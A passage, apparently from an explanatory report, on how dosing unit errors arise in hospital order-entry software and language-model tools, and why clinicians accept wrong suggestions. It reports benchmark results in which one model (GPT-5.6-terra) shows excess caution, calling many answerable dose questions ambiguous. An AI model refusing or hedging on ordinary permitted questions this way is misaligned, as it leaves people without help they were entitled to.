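On many order forms, each ingredient has its own box with a unit already attached. A number typed into the wrong box therefore gets that box's ingredient and unit. In the sodium case, according to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, the order included 14.7 mEq of sodium and 982 mg of calcium. Someone typed the calcium number into the sodium box, where it became 982 mEq of sodium. As sodium chloride, that would be about 57 g of salt instead of less than 1 g. The infant went into cardiac arrest and died.

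This appears to be the death of Genesis Burkett at Advocate Lutheran General Hospital, near Chicago, in October 2010. CBS News' *Hospital Agrees To Pay $8.25M In Baby's Death From Overdose* puts the overdose at 60 times the prescribed sodium, close to the factor of 67 in the table. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Baby’s death illustrates how health IT can introduce complexity, error to system*, which summarizes a *Chicago Tribune* investigation, also reports that a pharmacy technician entered information in the wrong field.

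A legal review by Rubin, Nash and Safran (2012), *Medication error case settles for $8.25 million prior to trial*, describes how the error happened. It doesn't name the baby, but the details match. He was born at 24 weeks, weighed less than 2 lb and had successful heart surgery at about 40 days old. A physician then ordered an intravenous solution containing sodium chloride. Most orders at the hospital went electronically from the physician to the pharmacy's dispensing system, but that system wasn't connected to the machine that mixed individual bags, so a technician had to retype the order and made the error.

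Several people or devices could still have stopped the overdose:

- The compounding machine had automatic alerts, but nobody had activated them.
- The first label on the bag correctly showed what was in it. Someone then covered it with a second label that showed only what the physician had ordered, so a nurse who compared the visible label with the order would have found that they agreed.
- A blood test after the infusion showed abnormally high sodium. The resident assumed the result was a mistake and ordered another test, but not an urgent one. Eight hours later the second test was still not complete, and the baby's heart stopped.

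The hospital has since activated the alerts, and its pharmacists now compare each bag's contents with the label before the bag leaves the pharmacy. Staff must also repeat a blood test immediately if a physician suspects the first result is wrong.

As in Las Vegas, the physician's original order was right. But here the field supplied mEq automatically, and the technician did not choose a wrong unit from a menu or make a conversion error. A rule requiring staff to select the unit for each drug might not have helped, since mEq is a normal unit for sodium. The number, rather than the unit, looked wrong, at least to anyone who knew how much sodium a baby of that size should receive.

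### Missing dose limits

A missing dose limit allows a unit error to continue, though it does not create the error. In the sodium case, the hospital had not switched on the machine's alerts. For zinc, there may have been no alerts to switch on, since ISMP (2020) said critical dose warnings were not available for intravenous zinc and other trace elements in parenteral nutrition. Prescribers often order trace elements in micrograms because the body needs only tiny amounts of these nutrients.

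Patient Safety Solutions notes that the institute had published a warning about a very similar zinc overdose in September 2007, less than a year after Alyssa Shinn's death. In 2019, a physician could still order a thousand times too much zinc for a child without seeing an alert.

A rough limit would have been enough. A typical two-year-old weighs about 12 kg, so even the ceiling of 250 mcg/kg that the institute later recommended would have allowed only 3 mg of zinc, and the order was for 700 mg.

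Sometimes a system has the right warning but doesn't show it for every way of placing an order. The Pew Charitable Trusts describes an anesthesiologist who ordered prochlorperazine, an anti-nausea drug, for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. The drug was part of an order set, a prepared bundle of medicines and tests, and the software gave no allergy alert when it was ordered that way. The error didn't involve units, but the same gap could affect a dose range check, and the prescriber would have no way to tell.

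### How many errors come from the software

These cases can't show how often such errors occur, which Walsh, Adams and colleagues (2006) tried to measure in *Medication Errors Related to Computerized Order Entry for Children*. They reviewed 352 randomly selected hospital admissions of children, 3 to 12 months after computerized ordering was introduced. Among 6,916 medication orders, they found 104 errors and attributed 20 of them, or 19 percent, to the design of the computer system.

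| Computer-related error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong selection from a drop-down list | 9 |
| Order from a pediatric order set that did not suit the patient | 8 |
| Same drug ordered twice, in different strengths of syrup, to get around a limit in the software | 2 |
| Wrong number typed (5 instead of 50) | 1 |

Walsh and colleagues found 20 computer-related errors, about one in 350 orders. Nine of these were drop-down errors, about one in 770 orders. They judged 7 of the 20 serious and the other 13 to have little potential for harm. The categories don't separate wrong units from other mistakes. A drop-down error could be a wrong drug, route or frequency, so it's unclear how many of the nine, if any, involved a unit.

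They also found four preventable drug injuries that began with the order and that the software had neither caused nor prevented. A count of computer-related errors leaves out such injuries, but a physician who relies on the system to catch mistakes would probably care about them too.

The study is 20 years old and covers the first year of a new system, when people were still learning to use it and may have made more of these errors than they would with experience. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) covers the first four years after a large children's hospital introduced order entry. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 hospital medication errors are IT-related* reports that technology contributed to a third of prescribing errors overall and 43 percent in the fourth year.

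The share could have risen to 43 percent because other kinds of prescribing error became less common, rather than because the software got worse. The rate fell during the first year, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but Patient Safety Learning (2024), in a summary with the same title as the paper, reports that after four years it was no different from the rate immediately after the system's introduction. Experience alone evidently did not solve the problem at this hospital.

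Despite these errors, electronic ordering may still be safer than paper. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products cites a children's hospital that combined electronic ordering with automated compounding and then had errors in 0.27 percent of its parenteral nutrition prescriptions over seven years. The article compares this with a national figure of 1.6 percent. That figure seems to come from the 2009 study at a single university hospital, so the comparison may be between two hospitals with different patients and different ways of finding errors. The gap is large enough to suggest a real benefit, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit came from the software.

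### The closest parallel to a wrong recommendation

Of the four parenteral nutrition cases, the 2019 case comes closest to a physician accepting a wrong unit from a machine. The software put the wrong unit in the physician's own order, and the physician approved it. The illustrative order for 500 g follows the same pattern. In the other three cases, the pharmacy introduced the error after the physician had placed the order. The boy's physician had used a template meant for smaller children, but the doses were correct when read per kilogram.

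The template supplied only the unit, and the physician presumably already had the number 700 in mind. A language model could supply the entire dose to a physician who has no number in mind, which would make the error harder to recognize. But the physician could correct the unit in a language model's answer before ordering the drug, which the template did not allow.

We don't know whether the physician in 2019 read "mg" and accepted it or never looked at the unit. A physician who never looked might have caught the error if the form had required a choice of unit, but one who accepted "mg" would have needed a reminder of the usual dose.

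## How language models produce wrong doses

A language model can supply the whole dose and the reasons for it, so errors can start in more places than in an ordering template. Some are familiar, such as a weight in the wrong unit, while others come from the way language models generate text.

### From the patient's notes to the order

Suppose a physician gives a model a patient's notes and asks for an oral dose of the illustrative drug at 10 mg/kg. The patient weighs 110 lb, or 50 kg, so the answer should be 500 mg. The model has to find the weight in the notes and the dosing rule in a source, pick the rule for this patient and route, convert pounds to kilograms, multiply, and write the order. The table gives a made-up example of an error at each step.

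| Step | Example of an error | Dose in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the patient's data | The notes say "weight 110" and the model assumes kilograms | 1,100 mg |
| Retrieving a source | The search finds a drug with a similar name, given at 2 mg/kg | 100 mg |
| Copying the dose | The model uses the rule for injections, 1 mg/kg | 50 mg |
| Converting units | The model turns 500 mg into 5 g | 5 g |
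| Arithmetic | The model multiplies 10 by 50 and gets 600 | 600 mg |
| Writing the order | The model works out 500 mg but writes "500 g" | 500 g |

If the mistake comes early, every later step can still be correct, as happened when a nurse recorded the toddler's weight as 25 kg instead of 25 lb. Only the last row produces the illustrative order for 500 g, and its reasoning is correct until the final unit.

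Tools such as OpenEvidence use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model bases its answer on those passages, so it doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the drug in training. But a drug reference may list a dozen doses on one page, for different ages, routes and degrees of kidney disease, and the model can copy the wrong one. Tables are a particular risk for unit errors because the unit may appear only in a column heading. If the software splits the document between the heading and the row, the model gets the number alone and has to fill in a unit.

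Searching the web can also make some answers worse. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. They gave it 83 lists of medicines and asked whether any two medicines on each list interacted. Allowing one web search raised the average share of correct answers from 54.7 to 69.2 percent. But for lists with no interaction, the median fell from 100 to 40 percent, presumably because the search found something that looked like an interaction. GPT-4o is an old model now, but newer ones can still retrieve a page that looks relevant and doesn't apply.

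A model can also use a correct number for the wrong purpose. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from Reddit about taking 2,000 mg of acetaminophen at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, another older OpenAI model, approved it because the total came to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. The model did not check the amount per dose, which was twice the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

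### Why the number and the unit can come apart

A language model generates text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. In "500 mg", the number and the unit are normally separate tokens, so the model predicts the unit after "500" is already written, and "mg" and "g" are both candidates.

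For a familiar drug, a language model should almost always choose "mg" correctly, because it will have learned from training text that repeatedly pairs the drug's name with a dose such as 500 mg. This association is probably weaker for rarely used drugs and for drugs that people write about in two units. Doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, for example, appear as both 1 g and 1,000 mg. Both are correct, but the same numbers and units can also be combined as 1,000 g or 1 mg.

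Ordinary software can store a dose as a number with a unit attached. To show 500 mg in grams, it divides by 1,000 and changes the label in the same operation. The attached unit can still be wrong, as it was in the zinc template, but it won't change by itself between one line and the next. Generated text doesn't link numbers to units this way, so a model could write "500 mg" in its explanation and "500 g" in the order without triggering an error message. Newer models often write out long reasoning and check it before they answer, which should catch many of these errors, but the check is also generated text and can fail in the same ways.

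Henry and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave GPT-4o the names of 38 drugs and asked for a complete order for each. For diphenoxylate/atropine, a diarrhea medicine, the model wrote a dose of 5 mg/0.05 mg but an amount of one tablet. Each tablet contains 2.5 mg/0.025 mg, so the dose requires two. Both parts of the order looked normal, and only someone who knew the tablet's strength could see that they disagreed.

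Asking the same model about tablet strengths might not have helped. In a separate test with 290 drugs, GPT-4o correctly listed every available form and strength for 138, and it listed an average of 1.14 nonexistent forms or strengths per drug. A physician who checked a dose against such a list might match it to a product that doesn't exist.

### Why a wrong dose reads like a right one

A language model uses the same process to generate correct doses, wrong doses and the text around them. The order "Take 500 g by mouth twice a day" is as grammatical as the correct one, and the model can follow it with accurate remarks about side effects. A colleague who isn't sure of a dose may hesitate or say they need to look it up. Models can also express uncertainty, but they don't reliably do so where they have made an error.

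*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared two scores for 300 answers that six models gave to patients' questions. One score measured how risky the wording was, including dose instructions and overconfident claims, and the other measured how many of the facts physicians considered essential were unsupported by the answer. The scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.065), so the wording of these answers gave almost no indication of how many essential facts were missing. Two of the three medically trained models also made more overconfident claims than the general models they were paired with. But all six models are far smaller than the ones most clinicians use, and Doshi did not test whether the doses were correct.

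Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. *Don't stop the heart* tested GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, on 20 cases of low blood potassium, where giving too much potassium at once can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The researchers ran each case three times with a dosing guideline written by a panel of clinicians and three times without it. The model had to recommend a target potassium level, a dose, a route, a schedule of blood tests and any other treatment, and to rate its confidence.

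Without the guideline, GPT-5-Chat made 165 errors and its average accuracy was 45 percent. With the guideline, it made 104 errors and its average accuracy was 65 percent. Those figures fit 300 scored recommendations in each condition, five for each of the 60 runs. The model rated its confidence as high in every response, so a physician could not have used the ratings to find the errors. Recommendations about doses and other treatments had the highest error rates, with or without the guideline.

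The 54 outside clinicians who reviewed the cases agreed at least somewhat with the management in the guideline, which served as the answer key, only 66.8 percent of the time, so some of the model's errors may have been choices that a reasonable clinician would accept. This explanation is weaker for the runs in which the model was given the guideline and still departed from it in about a third of its recommendations.

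### Rules and real patients

Kousar and colleagues tested a simpler task, in which the rules are printed on the package. Their benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions, most of them from Reddit, about whether an adult can take a particular dose of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. The correct answer is yes, no or ambiguous. Questions are ambiguous mainly when they leave out something essential, such as the time of the previous dose. The researchers put each question to eight models five times and scored each model's most common answer.

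Accuracy ranged from 44.8 to 62.2 percent. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 49.6 percent.

The most recent OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.6-terra, scored only 54.8 percent, but it made different mistakes from the older models. It approved 14.9 percent of the doses it should have refused, compared with 48.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 60.5 percent for the small open model Mistral-7B. It correctly refused 48.2 percent of the prohibited doses and must have called nearly all the rest ambiguous. Much of its low score therefore came from excess caution, which is less dangerous than approving an overdose but gives little help to someone deciding whether to take another tablet.

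GPT-5.6-terra was also the most consistent of the eight models. On average, 93.6 percent of its five responses to a question agreed with its most common answer, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

Giving the models a sheet of drug facts improved their accuracy, as the guideline did in the potassium study, but it could also make them overlook missing information. A reminder to check the dose, the timing and any missing information made them more cautious but sometimes less accurate. The models were answering short consumer questions about two drugs, so the percentages don't apply to physicians' orders. The results suggest that a model can have the right rule and still fail to apply it.

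Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, using real patients' records from northwest England. The model gpt-oss-120b, released by OpenAI in August 2025, reviewed 277 patients' medicines without access to a drug reference, and an experienced clinician graded its reviews. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and wrongly flagged about 17 percent of those who didn't. But it identified all the problems and proposed the right response for only 46.9 percent of patients.

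The researchers found 178 failures. Mistakes in applying knowledge to the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors six to one, which implies about 25 factual errors. In some cases, the model followed a standard guideline without adjusting it for the patient. In others, it was overconfident about something uncertain or misunderstood how the health service delivers care.

The sample deliberately included many complicated patients, so 46.9 percent is not an estimate for general practice as a whole. The model is more than a year old, although Normand and colleagues saw the same patterns in other leading models of the time. For dosing, the finding suggests that a model can give a drug's usual dose correctly and still fail to adjust it for a patient who needs a different one.

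### Calculation and unit conversion

The main test of medical arithmetic is MedCalc-Bench, in which a model must apply one of 55 medical calculators to a patient's notes. According to *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), models in the original test often failed even when the question named the calculator. They took the wrong data from the notes, chose the wrong rule or got the arithmetic wrong.

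Many of these calculators estimate something a physician may use to choose a dose, such as kidney function or the severity of liver disease, rather than the dose itself. A unit error in the estimate can still lead to a wrong dose. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a waste product that reflects kidney function, in milligrams per deciliter, while British laboratories use micromoles per liter. For the same blood, the British number is about 88 times the American one. A model that put the British number into a formula meant for the American unit would calculate that healthy kidneys had almost stopped working, and might reduce the dose of a drug that the patient needed in full.

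*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, several of which changed the answers treated as correct. It also argues that the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can remember a formula and do decimal arithmetic without help. For equation-based calculators, an answer must be within 5 percent of the correct one. An answer that is 6 percent off gets the same mark as one that is a thousand times too large, so the overall score shows little about how dangerous the mistakes are.

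Grading each step gives more information. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) removed 108 faulty or outdated cases from the original 1,048 and graded formula choice, data extraction and arithmetic separately. The audit proposes a further change, supplying the calculators and testing whether a model extracts the right values and picks the right calculator and unit converter. That would come closer to testing the skill that matters here. None of the studies discussed here reports a separate score for unit conversion on a model released in late 2026.

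### NOHARM and the clinical tools

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested consultation advice more broadly in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They based 100 cases on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the answer. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The main results in the 2026 version cover 20 general language models and four clinical tools that retrieve sources.

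The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. In a separate trial with 101 physicians, access to AI led to better treatment plans than conventional resources alone, so the errors need to be weighed against this benefit.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were failures to recommend something, but the scoring could hide some wrong doses. An answer with the right drug and a different dose gets half credit. That makes more sense for a small disagreement, such as five days of an antibiotic instead of seven, than for a recommendation of 500 g of the correct drug, which the automated grader might also treat as partly right. The 500 g answer would count as harmful only if the grader matched it to an action that the physicians had rated as harmful,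 and their list is unlikely to have included a dose that large.

The results also led to a dispute between Doximity, which runs a professional network for physicians, and OpenEvidence. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Doximity's AI assistant, Ask, received the top score. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, objected that a rigorous study would not let an AI system ask for a retest, and that this one had not been peer-reviewed.

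Wu and colleagues disclose that one system's representatives asked to repeat a manual test because they were in the middle of an update, and the paper shows both results. Nadler is right that a second attempt could give one product an advantage. But the objection is mainly about the ranking, and the study found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools. The objection also doesn't explain the other systems' errors.

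Evidence about OpenEvidence's dosing advice is mixed. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication and, when asked about managing miscarriage, summarized research that did not apply (UW School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026). According to a notice from Wisconsin health librarians, the team asked specific questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies in the tool's summaries of its sources (WHSLA, *Article of Interest*, 2026).

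The study therefore shows that such errors happen, but not how often. As with the tenfold errors in incident reports, the overdose alone doesn't show whether the model confused two units.

OpenEvidence did much better in a test by Surbaugh and colleagues, described in Pharmacy Times (2026). They asked four AI tools how to start long-acting injectable antipsychotics and what to do after a missed dose. OpenEvidence got one answer wrong and was 95 percent accurate, which implies about 20 questions. ChatGPT was 40 percent accurate. So few questions about one group of drugs can't show how OpenEvidence would do with heart medicines, and one wrong answer in 20 would still be a lot for a tool that physicians use every day.

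The results from the Wisconsin paper and the NOHARM tests may already be out of date. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company introduced three new models in September 2026, after both sets of results, and that its Darwin model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on medical exams. Choosing an answer on that test is different from writing a dose, however, because the exam supplies the number and the unit.

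Doximity published its own comparison the following month. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's new dose verification tool outperformed general-use AI models, which Doximity described as full of errors. Doximity has a commercial interest in both findings because it is selling the tool as a remedy for these errors. Independent studies support the finding that general models get doses wrong, but someone other than Doximity needs to test the claim that its tool does better.

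### How a unit error would appear in the scores

None of the studies in the table reports unit errors as a separate category, so a swapped unit would have to appear under some other heading.

| Study | What the scorers counted | Where a wrong unit would appear |
|---|---|---|
| *Don’t stop the heart* | Inappropriate recommendations on dose, route and other parts of treatment | Among the dose errors |
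| Kousar and colleagues | Wrong answers of yes, no or ambiguous | Only if it changed the answer |
| Normand and colleagues | Five patterns of failure | Probably among the factual errors |
| *From Scores to Steps* | Errors in formula, data extraction and arithmetic | Under extraction or arithmetic |
| Wu and colleagues | Actions matched to physicians' ratings | Possibly as a half-right answer |
| Henry and colleagues | Drug errors and poor abbreviations in written orders | Among the drug errors |

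The published summaries of the Wisconsin paper, the antipsychotic test and Doximity's comparison don't single out unit errors either.

Graders could also miss a wrong unit, particularly when the grader is another language model. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test for this. A model inserts a single harmful error into an answer to a health question, and the researchers check whether the graders detect it. One kind of inserted error is a wrong dose, quantity or strength "however it is expressed". This category would include grams written for milligrams, but it would not separate swapped units from changed numbers.

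Henry and colleagues come closest to providing a count. Six of their 38 orders contained drug errors, and they list all six. None of the six involves confusion between grams, milligrams and micrograms. The nearest is an order for one "puff" of a powder inhaler instead of one "inhalation", which doesn't change the amount of drug. The other errors include missing information and doses given too few times a day.

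Finding no unit errors in 38 orders shows only that the true rate is probably below about 8 percent. This follows from a rule of thumb that if a test of *n* answers turns up no errors of a certain kind, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*. Even 1,000 answers without a unit error would only show that the rate was probably below 0.3 percent. By Yesil's figures, clinicians sent OpenEvidence roughly 89 million questions about treatment and management in two and a half years, and 0.3 percent of those would be about 270,000. Many of the questions won't have involved a dose, and the real rate may be far lower, but a test with a few hundred cases is too small to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

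None of these studies describes a patient who received a dose in the wrong unit because of a language model. Such a case could easily go unrecognized, since few prescribing errors lead to an incident report and the person filing one might not record that a model had suggested the dose.

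## Why physicians accept wrong suggestions

A physician who knows that the illustrative drug's maximum single dose is 1,000 mg has enough information to reject an order for 500 g, and one who doesn't know can look it up. Researchers usually call the failure to reject such an order automation bias, but that term covers several different mistakes and their causes.

| Possible cause | What happens with the order for 500 g |
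|---|---|
| Not looking for other information | The physician never opens the drug reference |
| Looking without taking it in | The physician reads "maximum 1,000 mg" and doesn't notice the conflict |
| Anchoring on the displayed number | The physician starts from 500, which seems about right, and pays little attention to the unit |
| Trust in a usually correct tool | The tool has been right hundreds of times, so the physician assumes it is right again |
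| Time pressure | The physician would check, but the next patient is waiting |
| Effort of checking | The physician has time, but would have to leave the order and find the right page of the reference |

The causes of accepting a wrong suggestion overlap. Trust, time pressure and the effort of checking are all reasons not to look at the dosing reference, while anchoring could make a physician read it without noticing that it contradicts the order. Most experiments measure only whether people followed bad advice, so the results often fit more than one cause.

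### An experiment with electronic prescriptions

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the only experiment discussed here that included wrong doses. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each student worked through nine scenarios in a simulated order entry system. Each scenario included a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe as listed. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

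Each student worked through nine scenarios. Three had no decision support, three had an alert only for the unsafe medicine, and three had a false alert for a safe medicine but none for the unsafe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

| Result | No decision support | Correct decision support | Incorrect decision support |
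|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 159 of 324 (49.1%) | 28 of 338 (8.3%) | 277 of 356 (77.8%) |
| Wrong doses among the missed errors | 55 | 9 | 72 |
| Wrong drugs among the missed errors | 57 | 7 | 116 |
| Safe medicine left out | 24 (7.4%) | 18 (5.3%) | 229 (64.3%) |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students would otherwise have missed. But when the software did not flag the real error, students missed it more often than they did with no software (an omission error), even though they had the same kind of patient history and the same drug reference. Students also made commission errors, leaving out a medicine the patient needed in almost two-thirds of the scenarios with a false alert.

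The wrong-dose figures are counts rather than miss rates, but they can be roughly compared because the three conditions had similar numbers of scenarios. Correct alerts helped about as much with doses as with other errors. Incorrect decision support increased the number of missed wrong doses by about 30 percent, while missed wrong drugs doubled. Students may have missed so many wrong doses unaided that there was little room to get worse, or they may have kept checking doses while relying on the software to catch unsuitable drugs. The counts don't separate wrong units from wrong numbers.

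Students also introduced 94 wrong doses of their own while entering 4,065 medicines, or about one in 43. Most of the errors they introduced were copying mistakes.

In a third of the experiment's scenarios, an extra task interrupted students, but only while they were viewing drug information. With incorrect decision support, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, compared with 84 when there was no decision support. Nearly all the students who got a false alert therefore seem to have opened the reference at some point, yet 79.3 percent of those 116 missed the real error. The false alert probably sent them to the page for the safe medicine, so they may not have looked up the drug with the real error.

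The interruption, which required students to find three facts and remember them to calculate a dose before continuing, made no measurable difference to the share of errors they missed. When decision support was incorrect, they missed 79.2 percent of errors in comparable scenarios without an interruption and almost exactly the same share with one. Scenario complexity had no measurable effect on automation bias either. Students missed 75 percent of errors when the scenario contained 17 pieces of information instead of 6.

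Interruptions and complicated patients may still do harm on a busy ward. The half-finished order stayed on the screen during interruptions, so students could easily see where they had stopped. The complex scenarios may also not have been much harder than the simple ones, since without decision support students missed 48.3 percent of errors in the complex scenarios and 45.8 percent in the simple ones.

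Because the software never proposed a dose, the experiment is closer to a physician entering 500 g and getting no alert from the dose range check than to a tool recommending 500 g. The participants were students with an average age of 24, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing, so the percentages may not apply to experienced physicians.

### Looking without noticing

Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments outside medicine with conflicting results. In some, people who followed wrong advice had looked at less of the information that would have shown it was wrong. In others, people had opened all the information they needed to detect the error but still followed the advice.

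In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 to 39 percent.

Readers' sensitivity fell by almost half on those cases, but their eye movements changed much less. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The readers seem to have looked at the images nearly as much as before but acted less often on what they saw. This was a small pilot study, and the AI output was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the drop in sensitivity may be larger or smaller in ordinary screening.

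When the tool marked something harmless, the readers correctly dismissed the case 39 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent without AI. They were apparently more willing to overrule a false alarm than to look for something the tool had not marked. Failing to flag a 500 g dose could therefore be more dangerous than unnecessarily flagging a 500 mg dose.

A physician might look directly at "500 g" in a dosing order and read it as "500 mg" because they expect milligrams. This is a guess, since none of the studies discussed here tracked physicians' eyes while they read doses.

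### Trust and anchoring

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how radiologists respond to a tool's suggestions after they have had a chance to develop some trust in it. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

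| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect sizes (r) were 0.93, 0.96 and 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists also followed it most, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

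Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the difference between the two columns reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly without a suggestion, about half of their 60-point difference would come from the harm of bad advice. In a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) also notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

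In comments reported by Health Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust AI might "start mindlessly following" its results. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show that trust caused the errors. Every participant saw the ten correct suggestions first, so there was no comparison group that hadn't had the chance to build trust.

People can follow wrong advice even when they don't much trust its source. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even when they knew the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to AI or to a human expert. These results fit anchoring, in which a person starts from the answer in front of them and adjusts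 it too little. But someone who is unsure might also accept almost any advice because it seems better than a guess.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. The confidence a physician gains when a tool agrees with a dose is useful only if the tool is right.

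In another experiment, experience protected readers better against false AI findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent. With only three readers at each level, the difference from Dratsch and colleagues' results could easily be due to chance.

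Familiarity with the drug probably matters more for dosing than years in practice, and physicians often use OpenEvidence to look up topics outside their specialty.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

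Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received some wrong ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 percent in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

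The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the group with errors were correct. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the loss on the other three would have been about 28 points. Participants did not have to use the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of them in both groups did.

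The physicians' training did not prevent the effect, but it might have reduced it. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard with 72 physicians who also had AI training.

Qazi and colleagues' trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong recommendations are worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below that baseline. According to Liu and colleagues, correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though they presumably mean that the odds were ten times as high.

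### Reviewing AI drafts

A physician who signs an order drafted by a language model is editing rather than diagnosing. Studies of AI-drafted discharge summaries and patient messages are therefore closer to this task than studies of diagnosis are, although they mostly examine errors the models made rather than ones researchers planted.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the most relevant result, which comes from a trial in a pediatric emergency department. A language model drafted the discharge documents for 58 children, and physicians edited 48 of the drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 additions that the child's record did not support, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded incorrectly.

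A swapped unit resembles a wrongly expanded abbreviation more than an unsupported addition. A physician who knows the patient may wonder where an invented treatment came from, because it is extra material. A wrong expansion appears where the reader expects to find something, as "g" does after "500". The comparison isn't exact, because an order for 500 g contradicts the drug's maximum dose, while a wrong expansion may contradict only the original notes. Reviewers found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in the trial's final records.

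The trial also shows why the number of edits is a poor measure of safety. Physicians changed 83 percent of the drafts but left most of the wrong expansions in place. After correcting the wording of an order, physicians may feel that they have reviewed it, even if they haven't checked the dose.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports another example of physicians catching a fabricated statement. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced of the six left it in. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result agrees with the pediatric trial.

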